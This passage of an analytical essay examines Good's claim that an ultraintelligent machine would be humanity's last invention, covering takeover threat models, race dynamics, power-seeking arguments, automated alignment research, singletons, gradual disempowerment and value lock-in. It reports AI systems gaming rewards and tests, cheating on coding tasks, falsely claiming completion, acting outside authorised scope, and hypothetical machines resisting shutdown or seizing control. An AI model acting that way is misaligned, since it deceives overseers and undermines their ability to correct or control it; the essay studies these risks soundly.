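Even a willing machine might be unable to explain itself. Conitzer imagines AI that understands the world through concepts people cannot grasp. It might want to know what people thought of its plans, but he compares asking them to asking a dog that has never been abroad whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey. Good's condition assumes both that the machine would give people instructions and that they could follow them.

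If the condition fails, people may lose the ability to invent, not just the need to. Invention takes materials, energy, equipment and some freedom to experiment. A machine that controlled these could withhold them, or it could kill everyone. It might let people tinker, but they would probably not invent a way to regain control, because the machine would be better at inventing. In a milder failure, the machine would ignore people and leave them enough to live on. Good's conclusion would then be false, because people would still need to invent things for themselves.

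### Turing's broadcast and Good's change of mind

Turing (1951), Good's wartime superior, considered whether machines would take control fourteen years before Good published his condition. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, whose idea Turing presented on the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, proposed that a schoolmaster should educate a machine much as he would a child, using one key to signal pleasure and another pain. Turing thought that such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could become cleverer by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

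Turing's reasons are all about what machines would be able to do. He did not explain why a machine raised by a schoolmaster would want control, or whether it would use that control badly. He even thought that intellectuals who feared for their jobs were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines.

Good came to expect a takeover too. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Barrat later got a copy from Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it, Good recalled opening his 1965 paper with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He called people lemmings and thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the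 machines from taking over.

The note is only a few sentences long and contains no new argument about machines, but Good's reason differs from Turing's. A docile machine may be possible, yet people may still fail to build one because each country fears that another will finish first. In that case, better research on control would help only if the rivals waited for its results.

Conitzer has worked out when competition has this effect. In his model, two rivals each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the side that does it, and each project that starts causes expected damage of r to both sides.

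| Expected damage per project, r | Neither starts | Both start | One side starts alone | The side that held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 each | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0 | −0.5 each | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −2 each | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Starting changes a side's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other side does, so both start if r is below 1. Each then ends up with 1 − 2r, which is worse than if neither had started when r is above 0.5. When r is between 0.5 and 1, the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Good's pessimism fits this range. When r is above 1, starting harms even the side that does it, so a rival who understands the risk has no reason to start.

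The result changes if the damage happens at most once, however many projects start. Conitzer compares this to two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too. But if each expects the other not to, neither has a reason to start, provided that r is above 1. In this version, the rivals can avoid disaster if they can convince each other that they will hold back. So competition alone does not make the outcome as inevitable as Good thought.

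### Why loss of control might be the default

Others argue that people would probably lose control even without a race. Thorstad traces the best-known version of this argument to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and to Yudkowsky. The argument begins with the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, so a system of almost any ability could have almost any aim. If that is right, a system would not start to care about people just because it became more intelligent.

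The next step in the argument is that acquiring resources, improving oneself and avoiding shutdown help with almost any aim, so a machine with a harmless-sounding goal might compete with people for energy and materials and resist being switched off. Bostrom also expects an intelligence explosion to give one project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world, so nobody could stop that project's machine if it had the wrong goals.

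In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that there would be no second attempt at controlling a superintelligent AI. Engineers normally learn from failures such as collapsed bridges and exploded rockets, but they couldn't learn from a machine that overpowered everyone. Tests on weaker machines might not show how a more powerful one would behave.

A machine's goals can be dangerous without being malicious. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligence asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given everyone tumours, because that is the fastest way to test treatments. Real systems have made similar mistakes on a small scale. Researchers rewarded one agent for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.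 Another agent, which had learned to open chests with keys, began to collect keys and ignore the chests.

### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that such mistakes will happen, but he denies that they make a catastrophe likely. In 2012 Bostrom argued that certain aims are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents" because they help with many different goals. Thorstad replies that an agent may have a use for something but not pursue it, or pursue it only within limits. He wants money, which would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To show that machines are dangerous, someone would have to show that the machines would care so little about everything else that they would permanently disempower humanity to get more power.

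Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that machines will seek power. Alexander Turner and his co-authors showed in 2021 that, in a simple model of decision-making, most possible sets of values favour keeping options open. Shutdown closes nearly all of those options. As a simplified example, an agent that ranks 100 possible outcomes at random, including shutdown, has only a 1 in 100 chance of ranking shutdown first.

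Thorstad objects that agents do not get their values at random. There are far more ways to harm an old woman who is trying to cross the street than to help her, but a decent person who helps her is not just lucky to have the right values. He also imagines adding "Dreamland" to the model, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would go there. So either the danger has an easy solution, or counting outcomes is a poor way to predict what an agent will do. This is a strong objection to the theorem, but it matters less to the worry that training gives machines slightly wrong values, which does not require values to be random.

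Thorstad also expects capable language models to understand what people mean. He put Russell's cancer example to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused to infect anyone and gave sensible moral reasons. Russell's machine, which takes instructions literally, is evidently a poor picture of a language model. But a model may describe the right action and still not take it when it has a task to finish. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Both models could presumably have explained why cheating is wrong. These failures are still very far from an attempt to disempower humanity.

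In his earlier paper, Thorstad also doubted that machines would have the power to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Without an intelligence explosion, he sees less reason to expect what Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers". Some newer arguments rely on more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, making money and influencing people. Thorstad answers that machines would have to use these abilities to do much more than cause a financial crisis or misfire some weapons. He notes that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

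This is a fair reply to someone who predicts disaster from machines only a little better than today's, but it is less useful to someone who accepts the rest of Good's argument. A machine that made every human inventor redundant would be better than people at designing weapons, software and factories, and people who depended on it for new technology would probably give it access to many of these. Anyone who thinks machines will never be that powerful has a reason to doubt arrival or transfer, and therefore the last-invention claim itself.

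Thorstad's doubts about machines' goals apply however powerful the machines are. But they show only that nobody has established that machines would seize control. Good's conclusion that people need never invent again requires that machines would serve people. Thorstad asks for strong evidence before accepting predictions of catastrophe, and Good's condition should meet the same standard.

### Correcting mistakes along the way

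Control is more plausible if AI improves slowly. Thorstad points out, and Bostrom agrees, that slower progress would give rival projects time to catch up and people time to learn about the machines and react. They could find each fault while the machine was still too weak to do lasting damage, and correct it before building the next machine.

In 2026, developers found that some of their models had acted outside their authorised scope, and they delayed some releases. This partly fits the view that problems can be corrected gradually, since people noticed the problem and changed their plans. But in a report on its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". (An AI system is misaligned if its goals or behaviour differ from what people intended.) The company has since added tests for this behaviour,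 but it learned what its earlier tests had missed from real incidents, and developers can rely on learning that way only while the incidents are small.

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, think researchers can rely on trial and error only to a limited extent. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed in the aether, an invisible medium thought to carry light, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. They could be wrong for decades without hurting anybody. But if researchers wrongly believed that a powerful machine was safe, a company might release it before anyone discovered the mistake.

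### Machines that help to align machines

The current version of Good's condition is a plan to have AI systems do alignment research, which aims to make AI do what people intend. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's report on the project in which agents studied how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, asks whether language models could "help align themselves".

In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people first build agents that can do useful research and confirm that they are not scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of their own. These agents help make a slightly more capable generation safe and assess whether it is scheming. If the assessment is good enough, the new generation joins the research on the next, and people gradually hand over more of the work. The plan replaces Good's single leap with small steps, but it still requires a trustworthy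 machine at the start.

Every hand-over from one generation to the next also has to succeed. At gains of 10 per cent a generation, Chalmers's argument needs 49 generations for a hundredfold increase in intelligence. If each hand-over had a 99 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that all 49 succeeded would be about 61 per cent. For an overall chance of 95 per cent, each would need a chance of about 99.9 per cent. Real chances would not be independent. Better machines might be better at alignment research, but one generation might also pass a hidden fault on to the next.

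Even honest agents could wrongly assure people that a new system was safe. Much alignment research depends on judgements that people are bad at checking, such as how well results from a small model apply to a large one. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents with the same training may also make the same mistakes, so ten studies that agree can be much weaker evidence than they seem.

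Suppose researchers start with even odds that a new system is scheming, and each of ten reassuring studies halves those odds. If the studies are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose they all rely on one assumption that still has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and are worthless if it is. Then, even if no agent has lied and every experiment was run correctly, the probability is about 5 per cent, some fifty times higher.

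### Anthropic's experiment

The most direct test of the plan so far is an Anthropic study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to correct, including deception, making up facts and agreeing with users' false beliefs. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, using about 30 minutes of training on one chip for each attempt. They could not train the model to copy a more capable one, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

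A method's score depended on how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. For each fault, the researchers took the geometric mean of three to five tests, which rewards improvement on all of them. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53 per cent.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further checks still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

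Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas, which covered seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap over several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20 per cent. But the researchers had to submit their ideas untested, while the agents could learn from each attempt. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so some of its lead was probably luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

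In another test, a weaker model worked on a stronger one, as the step-by-step plan requires. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to correct all ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. However, the weaker and stronger models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 4.5 points for each doubling of training computing power, two points is the gain from using about 1.4 times as much computing power.

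Chen and colleagues found that the agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent, and excluded those cases from the results. They note that these agents did not try hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might manipulate the evaluation.

The study is good evidence that AI can reduce a fault once people have identified it and found a way to measure it. Good's condition requires more, because his machine would have to tell people about dangers they had not thought of. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents had nothing to work towards without a test, and that some faults may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written one. Other faults may appear only when an AI system works for days at a time, which would make each attempt at a correction much slower. Alignment might then improve more slowly than ability. Chen and colleagues also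 did not test whether the corrections survive extensive further training on other tasks.

The agents also gave up nothing by correcting faults in other models, so their results do not show whether a machine would give honest advice that made it easier for people to restrain or replace it. Opus 4.8 had already been through Anthropic's alignment training, so people had done some of the work of controlling it before they asked for its help.

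Researchers could test more of the plan by keeping one fault secret from the agents and checking whether the agents' corrections for known faults also reduce it. If they did, that would suggest the agents had improved the model's behaviour more generally. But people would still have to know about the secret fault to test for it.

Conitzer favors getting some help from AI, but thinks that fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms. If people handed over all of it, building the automated researcher would be the last alignment work they did, and they would have to get that right themselves. He doubts they could while they disagree on what recursive self-improvement might lead to. If companies go ahead anyway, he would rather they had an automated process of this kind than none.

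## Working out who would decide the long-term future

If machines invented everything people wanted, somebody would still have to decide which inventions to use and who should benefit from them. Good wrote little about this. Later writers have given it much more attention because they suspect that whoever decides first might keep deciding for a very long time.

### When little is left to invent

Bostrom calls a civilisation technologically mature when it has developed nearly every technology that is physically possible and useful. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he conjectured that a civilisation which never effectively stops doing research will eventually reach this state. This might take human researchers thousands of years. It might take far less time if machines did all the research, though they would still have to wait for experiments to finish and factories to be built. People would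 not need to invent anything after Good's machine, and once the machines reached technological maturity, they would have almost nothing left to invent either.

Even with mature technology, someone would still have to decide how to use it. Knowledge of biology can be used to end an epidemic or start one. Some things also stay scarce however good the technology becomes; for example, two groups cannot both use all the energy of the same star.

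Before technological maturity, one side can be stronger because it has better technology. Once every side has all the technology that physics allows, power depends on who holds the energy, materials and computers. A side that is briefly ahead in technology therefore has a reason to use its lead to secure those resources, since it may never have another.

### What a lead is worth

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the first project to go through a fast takeoff would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world if it chose. *Superintelligence 6* summarises his takeoff curve, on which a system passes the crossover and later matches the whole of human civilisation in capability. If the system reached that point while its nearest rival was still at the human level, it could use its superiority to stop the rival from catching up.

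Whether that happens depends on how long the lead is compared with the takeoff. Suppose a takeoff makes a system a million times more capable, at a steady percentage rate, and a second project follows the same path six months later.

| Length of the takeoff | Leader's greatest advantage over the follower |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1,000,000 times |
| 1 year | 1,000 times |
| 3 years | 10 times |
| 10 years | 2 times |

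If one project begins its takeoff six months before another and a takeoff lasts three months, the leader finishes three months before the follower starts. If a takeoff lasts ten years, the follower trails by at most a twentieth of the takeoff. Bostrom therefore expected a fast takeoff to produce a single winner and a slow one to leave several projects close together. He thought a moderate takeoff could go either way.

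The table doesn't show how large an advantage would be decisive. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that if a project with a billion-dollar budget became ten thousand times more productive, it would still produce a modest share of the world's output. If it became a thousand times more productive, it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. He also thought others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start seizing theirs. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in ability could give a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a fast change, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

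In the same discussion, one participant offered as a precedent the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others replied that the Spaniards had help from epidemics and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo thought this made the comparison better, since an AI could also set human factions against each other and advise one of them. The first participant also suggested that the United States might have been able to dominate the world with its first atomic bombs. Grace answered that even so, it would have been hard for any small group inside the bomb project to do it. Her answer also applies to AI companies, since the governments they operate under could take over their machines, and a company's lead could easily become a state's.

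### A decisive lead without a sudden jump

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to show that a single project could pull ahead even in a more gradual takeoff. He assumed that AI would change the world like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. A lead of three years would then give the same advantage as those 30 years if change were 10 times faster, and a lead of about four months would be enough if it were 100 times faster.

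Kokotajlo argued that a project could get that far ahead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's, without inventing faster than the rest of the world combined. In an invented example with 20 projects, the leader makes 12 discoveries a year and publishes none, while the others make 10 each and publish half. After five years the leader can use 535 discoveries and each rival can use 500, although the leader has made only about 6 per cent of the total.

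A lead of 7 per cent falls far short of world domination. Kokotajlo's argument depends on feedback enlarging the lead, since a project with more discoveries should also make new ones faster. He also overstates the lead by equating six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast to reach the 30 years he considers enough.

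In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo reported that he had found an important flaw in one of his key arguments a few months after writing the original post. One difficulty for any such argument is that a lead measured in months can shrink when everyone speeds up. If a rival is six months of ordinary work behind, and better AI makes both projects ten times as fast, the rival will finish that work in 18 days.

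The table above avoids this only because the follower in it gets no help through its slow early stages. So the result depends on who can use the leader's machines. If the leader keeps them to itself, the gap grows, which is why Ord expects self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. If it sells them, or spies copy them, everyone speeds up together. A leader that wants to stay ahead may therefore have to give up revenue it needs to buy chips.

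States might hoard their progress for longer. *The free world must prevail*, an essay that urges the United States to stay ahead of China, predicts that superintelligence will give a military advantage comparable perhaps only to that of nuclear weapons. But the history of nuclear weapons suggests that such an advantage may not last, and that its holder may not use it to take over the world. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States, which had not used its monopoly that way.

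### One decision-maker

A holder of a decisive advantage who used it fully would create a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls matters such as taxes and territory.

A singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world republic. It could also be a superintelligent machine, which most people might not notice if it did nothing except guarantee security. Even a moral code could qualify if everyone accepted it and helped to enforce it. A singleton therefore does not require an intelligence explosion. Bostrom thought that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, partly because people have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now also have international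 institutions.

Bostrom also saw reasons to want a single authority, provided it was a good one. It could end an arms race that no country can safely leave on its own, prevent a wasteful race to colonise space, and share out the benefits of a breakthrough that would otherwise go to one group. He also worried that competition might favour ways of living that nobody would choose. These problems would matter more in a world of mature technology, where very destructive weapons might be cheap and other stars reachable.

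If a singleton turned bad, nothing outside it could correct it. When one country ruins its economy today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to places that do better. Bostrom concedes that none of these safeguards would exist under a bad singleton. He suggests that a good one might preserve different societies within itself, but they would stay independent only as long as the singleton allowed it.

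### Many competing powers

Robin Hanson expects power to stay divided. In a 2014 blog post that Brundage quotes, he wrote that he could not see how one project could increase its intelligence vastly faster than the rest of the world, since intelligence consists of many separate skills. If progress comes from thousands of small improvements by different firms, each firm has to buy, copy or trade for what the others have found, and none gets far ahead.

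His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes such a world. Its main inhabitants are "ems", emulations of particular human brains that run on computers. Because anyone can copy a good worker, competition pushes the wages of ems down to about what it costs to run them, and the economy doubles every month or so. Ordinary people can no longer earn a living, but those who own land, shares or other assets can live well on the returns. Nobody rules this world, though it still has powerful cities and firms, and it changes too fast for anyone to fix its values in advance.

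In such a world people would have no need to invent, yet no single machine would have taken over. People would be like pensioners who rely on an economy they don't run. Whether they could keep their property would depend on the ems having reasons to respect it. Hanson usually answers that ems would want secure property for themselves and would find it risky to make an exception for one group of owners. That argument becomes weaker if people go from owning a large share of the economy, and having many dealings with everyone else in it, to being a small group of owners with nothing to offer except their claims.

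### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system seized power. In its account, economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to keep running. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it can't neglect or mistreat too many of them. A firm needs workers and customers. Cultures spread through human minds, so an idea that harmed all its followers would eventually have none left.

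AI weakens this dependence as it takes over more jobs. A government that gets its revenue from automated firms has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content. Kulveit and his co-authors compare it to states funded by oil, which have often been less accountable to their people. If machines also do the policing, there are no police officers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. The effects can spread from one area to another because those who gain economic power can use it to change the laws.

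Each step may look sensible to the people who take it, so the overall result can come about without anyone wanting it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and a general might fear losing battles for the same reason.

An invented example shows how this could happen through ordinary investment, without theft or broken contracts. Suppose people own 90 per cent of all wealth, and funds that machines run on behalf of no living person own the other 10 per cent. Both earn 20 per cent a year. The funds reinvest everything, while people spend a quarter of their returns, so their wealth grows by 15 per cent a year. People become enormously richer, but their share of the total falls to about 52 per cent after 50 years and 11 per cent after 100.

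A legislature could prevent this by taxing the funds, if people still controlled it. The main reply to Kulveit and his co-authors is therefore that people would see the danger and act, especially if honest machines warned them. Children and pensioners do little of the work in rich countries, yet they are not generally at the mercy of those who do. But working adults were once children and expect to grow old, and many of them love someone in one of these groups. Machines would have no such ties unless somebody gave them some. Warnings might not be enough either, since countries have run arms races despite plenty of advice about them.

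The last-invention claim assumes that machines will make human inventors redundant. Kulveit argues that this redundancy is dangerous, because people who are no longer needed lose one of their means of bargaining. They would lose much less bargaining power if machines replaced only inventors, since governments would still need human soldiers, nurses and builders. The argument therefore requires machines that can do almost all other work too.

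### How a decision could last

No one has ever made a society's values permanent. Leaders die, their successors disagree with them, and rivals invade. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), compares the present with molten glass, which people can shape until it sets. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, identifies three contentious claims in this view: that society is now fairly malleable, that people can shape the values of the future, and that an early malleable period leads to a later rigid one. MacAskill calls the rigid state lock-in, and he thinks AI could cause it.

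For some time the argument had little detailed support. The writer Holden Karnofsky had also predicted that AI might lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he listed this lack of support as a weak point of his own case. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and pointed readers to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman then worked the argument out in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022).

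They divide the problem into preserving a set of values and making sure institutions keep acting on them. Digital storage makes preservation fairly easy. Suppose five computers in different places each hold a copy of the values, each copy has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, and the survivors replace the failures. If failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same year is one in ten billion. The chance of losing the values is then about 0.01 per cent over a million years and almost 10 per cent over a billion. Five more copies would make even the billion-year risk negligible.

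A written document is not enough, because later generations would have to interpret it, and judges already disagree about the meaning of constitutions only a few centuries old. Finnveden and his co-authors propose storing whole minds, either AI systems that hold the values or emulations of particular people. An institution with a new problem could start up an original copy, explain the situation and ask for its judgement. If the copy changed its mind in an unwanted way while learning about the modern world, the institution could delete it and start again from the original.

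The institution would act on the values through AI systems that shared them. These systems would not age, and they could watch each other for signs of change. Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They claim that this would be technically feasible, not that anyone will do it.

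### Three premises of lock-in

The argument for lock-in assumes that AI can do everything the institution needs, that its builders can make it hold the intended goals, and that no outside power is strong enough to interfere. The second assumption is much the same as Good's condition that the machine stay under control. Someone who thinks people will not be able to control superintelligence can still expect lock-in, but of the machine's values instead of its makers'.

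In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson disputes that immortality implies stability. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values change greatly. Software can also last indefinitely, but in practice people keep changing it and it stops working properly. Immortality doesn't lead to a takeover either, since we can easily imagine many immortals competing with each other. Biologists long thought that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely.

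Hanson's examples are better evidence about what usually happens than about what is possible. Firms change because they hire new people and have to satisfy new customers, and programmers rewrite software because they want it to do something else. An institution that deliberately preserved its values, checked its copies and had no competitors would avoid many of these pressures. Finnveden and his co-authors could accept all of the examples and still defend their claim that lock-in is feasible. The examples are stronger evidence against MacAskill's suggestion that lock-in is likely.

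The regime would have to be extremely reliable, though. To have a 95 per cent chance of lasting a million years, it would have to keep its yearly chance of collapse below about one in 20 million. If a very stable regime in the past had lasted 300 years on average, the new one would have to be about 65,000 times less likely to collapse in any given year. Keeping more copies of its values wouldn't protect it from a mistake that affected all of them at once. If such a mistake had only a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, it would probably happen within the first million years. No regime could test itself against such risks beforehand, because the tests would take too long.

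Hanson also objects to the word "forever". He estimates that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, though that is too late to address concerns about the next million.

Hanson's most practical disagreement with MacAskill is about how to prevent lock-in. MacAskill would like a "long reflection", a safe period in which people could spend centuries working out what kind of future is best before they do anything irreversible. He accepts the paradox that people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in. Hanson replies that an authority strong enough to protect the long reflection, and to limit competition between nations, could itself lock in values. Competition might also make values converge in the long run, but Hanson guesses that central control would do so much faster.

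Competition and central authority are both dangerous, and the better choice depends partly on how easy it would be to undo each mistake. If competition turns out badly, people can set up a central authority later, provided that they survive and still have the power to do so. But abolishing an authority that controls every army may be impossible. This is a reason to wait only if competition leaves time to change course, which a race between superintelligent weapons programmes might not.

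### What a fast explosion adds

Most of these outcomes don't depend on a fast intelligence explosion, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence* connected them so closely with one that readers who doubt the explosion may reject them all.

| Outcome | Is a fast explosion necessary? | What else does it require? |
|---|---|---|
| One project gains a decisive advantage | Nearly, unless the project can hoard its progress for years | Rivals cannot copy or buy its machines, and governments do not step in |
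| A singleton | No | Conquest, agreement or shared values |
| Competition between many powers | No, and an explosion makes it less likely | Several groups have machines of similar ability |
| Gradual loss of influence | No | Machines replace people in most work, not only in invention |
| Lock-in | No | Machines keep to fixed goals, and no outsider can interfere |

Machines that out-invent people therefore raise the question of who decides the long-term future, whether they arrive over months or decades. The speed of the transition mostly affects how many groups have a say. In a slow transition, rivals can catch up, voters can object and lawmakers can correct some of their mistakes, but institutions also have time to get used to doing without people.

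### Living without useful work

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom examines what people would do with their lives if they stayed in charge and shared the benefits of superintelligent AI. He assumes that they have solved the political and technical problems, and asks whether the result would be worth having.

Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy from deep redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, nobody needs a job, but people can still fill their time with activities that require effort, such as getting fit or learning a language. Under deep redundancy, even these efforts are pointless as means to an end. A drug could make someone fit without exercise, a change to the brain could teach them the language, and a machine could choose presents for their friends better than they can. Deep redundancy extends Good's claim, which covers only inventing, to nearly everything people do for the sake of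 a result.

Bostrom thinks a good deal of value would survive. People could feel far more pleasure than they do now and have richer experiences of beauty and understanding. They could still do things for their own sake and could also give themselves artificial purposes. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could put the ball in the hole by hand, but she has chosen a goal that requires clubs. Other purposes would come from relationships and traditions. If a man wants his daughter to speak at his funeral, she can't fulfil his wish by sending a machine.

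Bostrom's book has to answer objections such as Bernard Williams's 1973 argument that an endless life would eventually become intolerably boring, unless the person changed so much that it was no longer her life. Bostrom separates the feeling of boredom from whether a life is really interesting. Technology could easily remove the feeling, but a person thrilled by the same trivial activity for ten thousand years might still have a dull life. Whether that matters is a disagreement about values, and a superintelligence could not settle it by inventing something.

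Robert Nozick raised a related worry in 1974 with his experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked. He thought most people would refuse to spend their lives in it because they want to do things, not merely feel as if they had. The people in *Deep Utopia* do act, but the results rarely depend on them. Someone who spends years on a mathematical proof has really found it, even if a machine could have produced it in a second. But if she valued the fact that others needed the proof, she has lost something that a game would only partly replace.

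Bostrom's utopia also depends heavily on the assumption that politics has been solved. In a competitive world like Hanson's, groups that spent their wealth on games and ceremonies could fall steadily behind groups that reinvested it, as in the example of the machine-run funds. The utopia would then need either an authority to restrain such competition or owners who didn't mind becoming a small part of the economy.

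Deciding might be one of the tasks that people still have a reason to do themselves. A machine could probably predict how a group of people would vote on the use of a distant star system, and perhaps how they would vote after a century of thought. If they want only the best decision, they could accept the prediction, but if they think the decision is legitimate only when they have made it, they would still have to meet, argue and vote.

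## Deciding what the claim means for timing and priorities

Every choice about how to use superintelligence depends on first deciding whether to build it soon, after a long delay, or never. Writers who accept much of Good's argument have reached opposite conclusions. They disagree partly about facts, such as how quickly safety research can reduce the danger, and partly about whose lives to count.

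### The case for haste

In 1965 Good tied human survival to the "early" construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Building it early makes sense if the machine would remove more danger, such as nuclear war, than it added. When Good later replaced "survival" with "extinction", he had evidently come to think it would add more than it removed.

A more direct argument is that people are dying now. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day, and that a superintelligence might find ways to cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares building one to having a risky operation for severe heart disease that will otherwise certainly kill the patient, and he thinks it is a mistake to compare it to Russian roulette.

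His simplest calculation compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. People now alive can expect to live about another 40 years on average. If medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. A launch with a probability x of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 per cent. Most of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

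In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave another reason for speed, based on the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. A superintelligence under human control could help people survive engineered diseases or new weapons, but surviving those would do much less to help people survive superintelligence. If all these technologies are coming anyway, it may be better for superintelligence to come first.

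As an invented example, suppose superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction and a new kind of biotechnology carries 10 per cent. If the biotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and cuts the biotechnology risk to 1 per cent, the chance is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79 per cent. But building superintelligence later leaves more time to make it safe. If the extra time lowered its risk from 20 to 12 per cent, the two orders would be equally good, and if the risk fell further, it would be better to wait. People could also make superintelligence come first by slowing down the biotechnology. Bostrom recommends holding back the most dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

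### Risks that accumulate and risks taken once

Bostrom calls a danger that accumulates with time a state risk. For example, the longer people go without a way to deflect asteroids, the more likely it is that one will hit them. A step risk is a one-time danger that comes from moving into a new situation. Someone on the roof of a burning building faces a state risk while she stays there and a step risk if she jumps to the next roof, but waiting makes sense if somebody is bringing a ladder.

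*Superintelligence 27*, from the online reading group on Bostrom's book, notes that Bostrom considered the state risks of life before AI low compared with the step risk of AI itself. He therefore did not welcome faster progress in computer hardware, despite his argument about the order of technologies.

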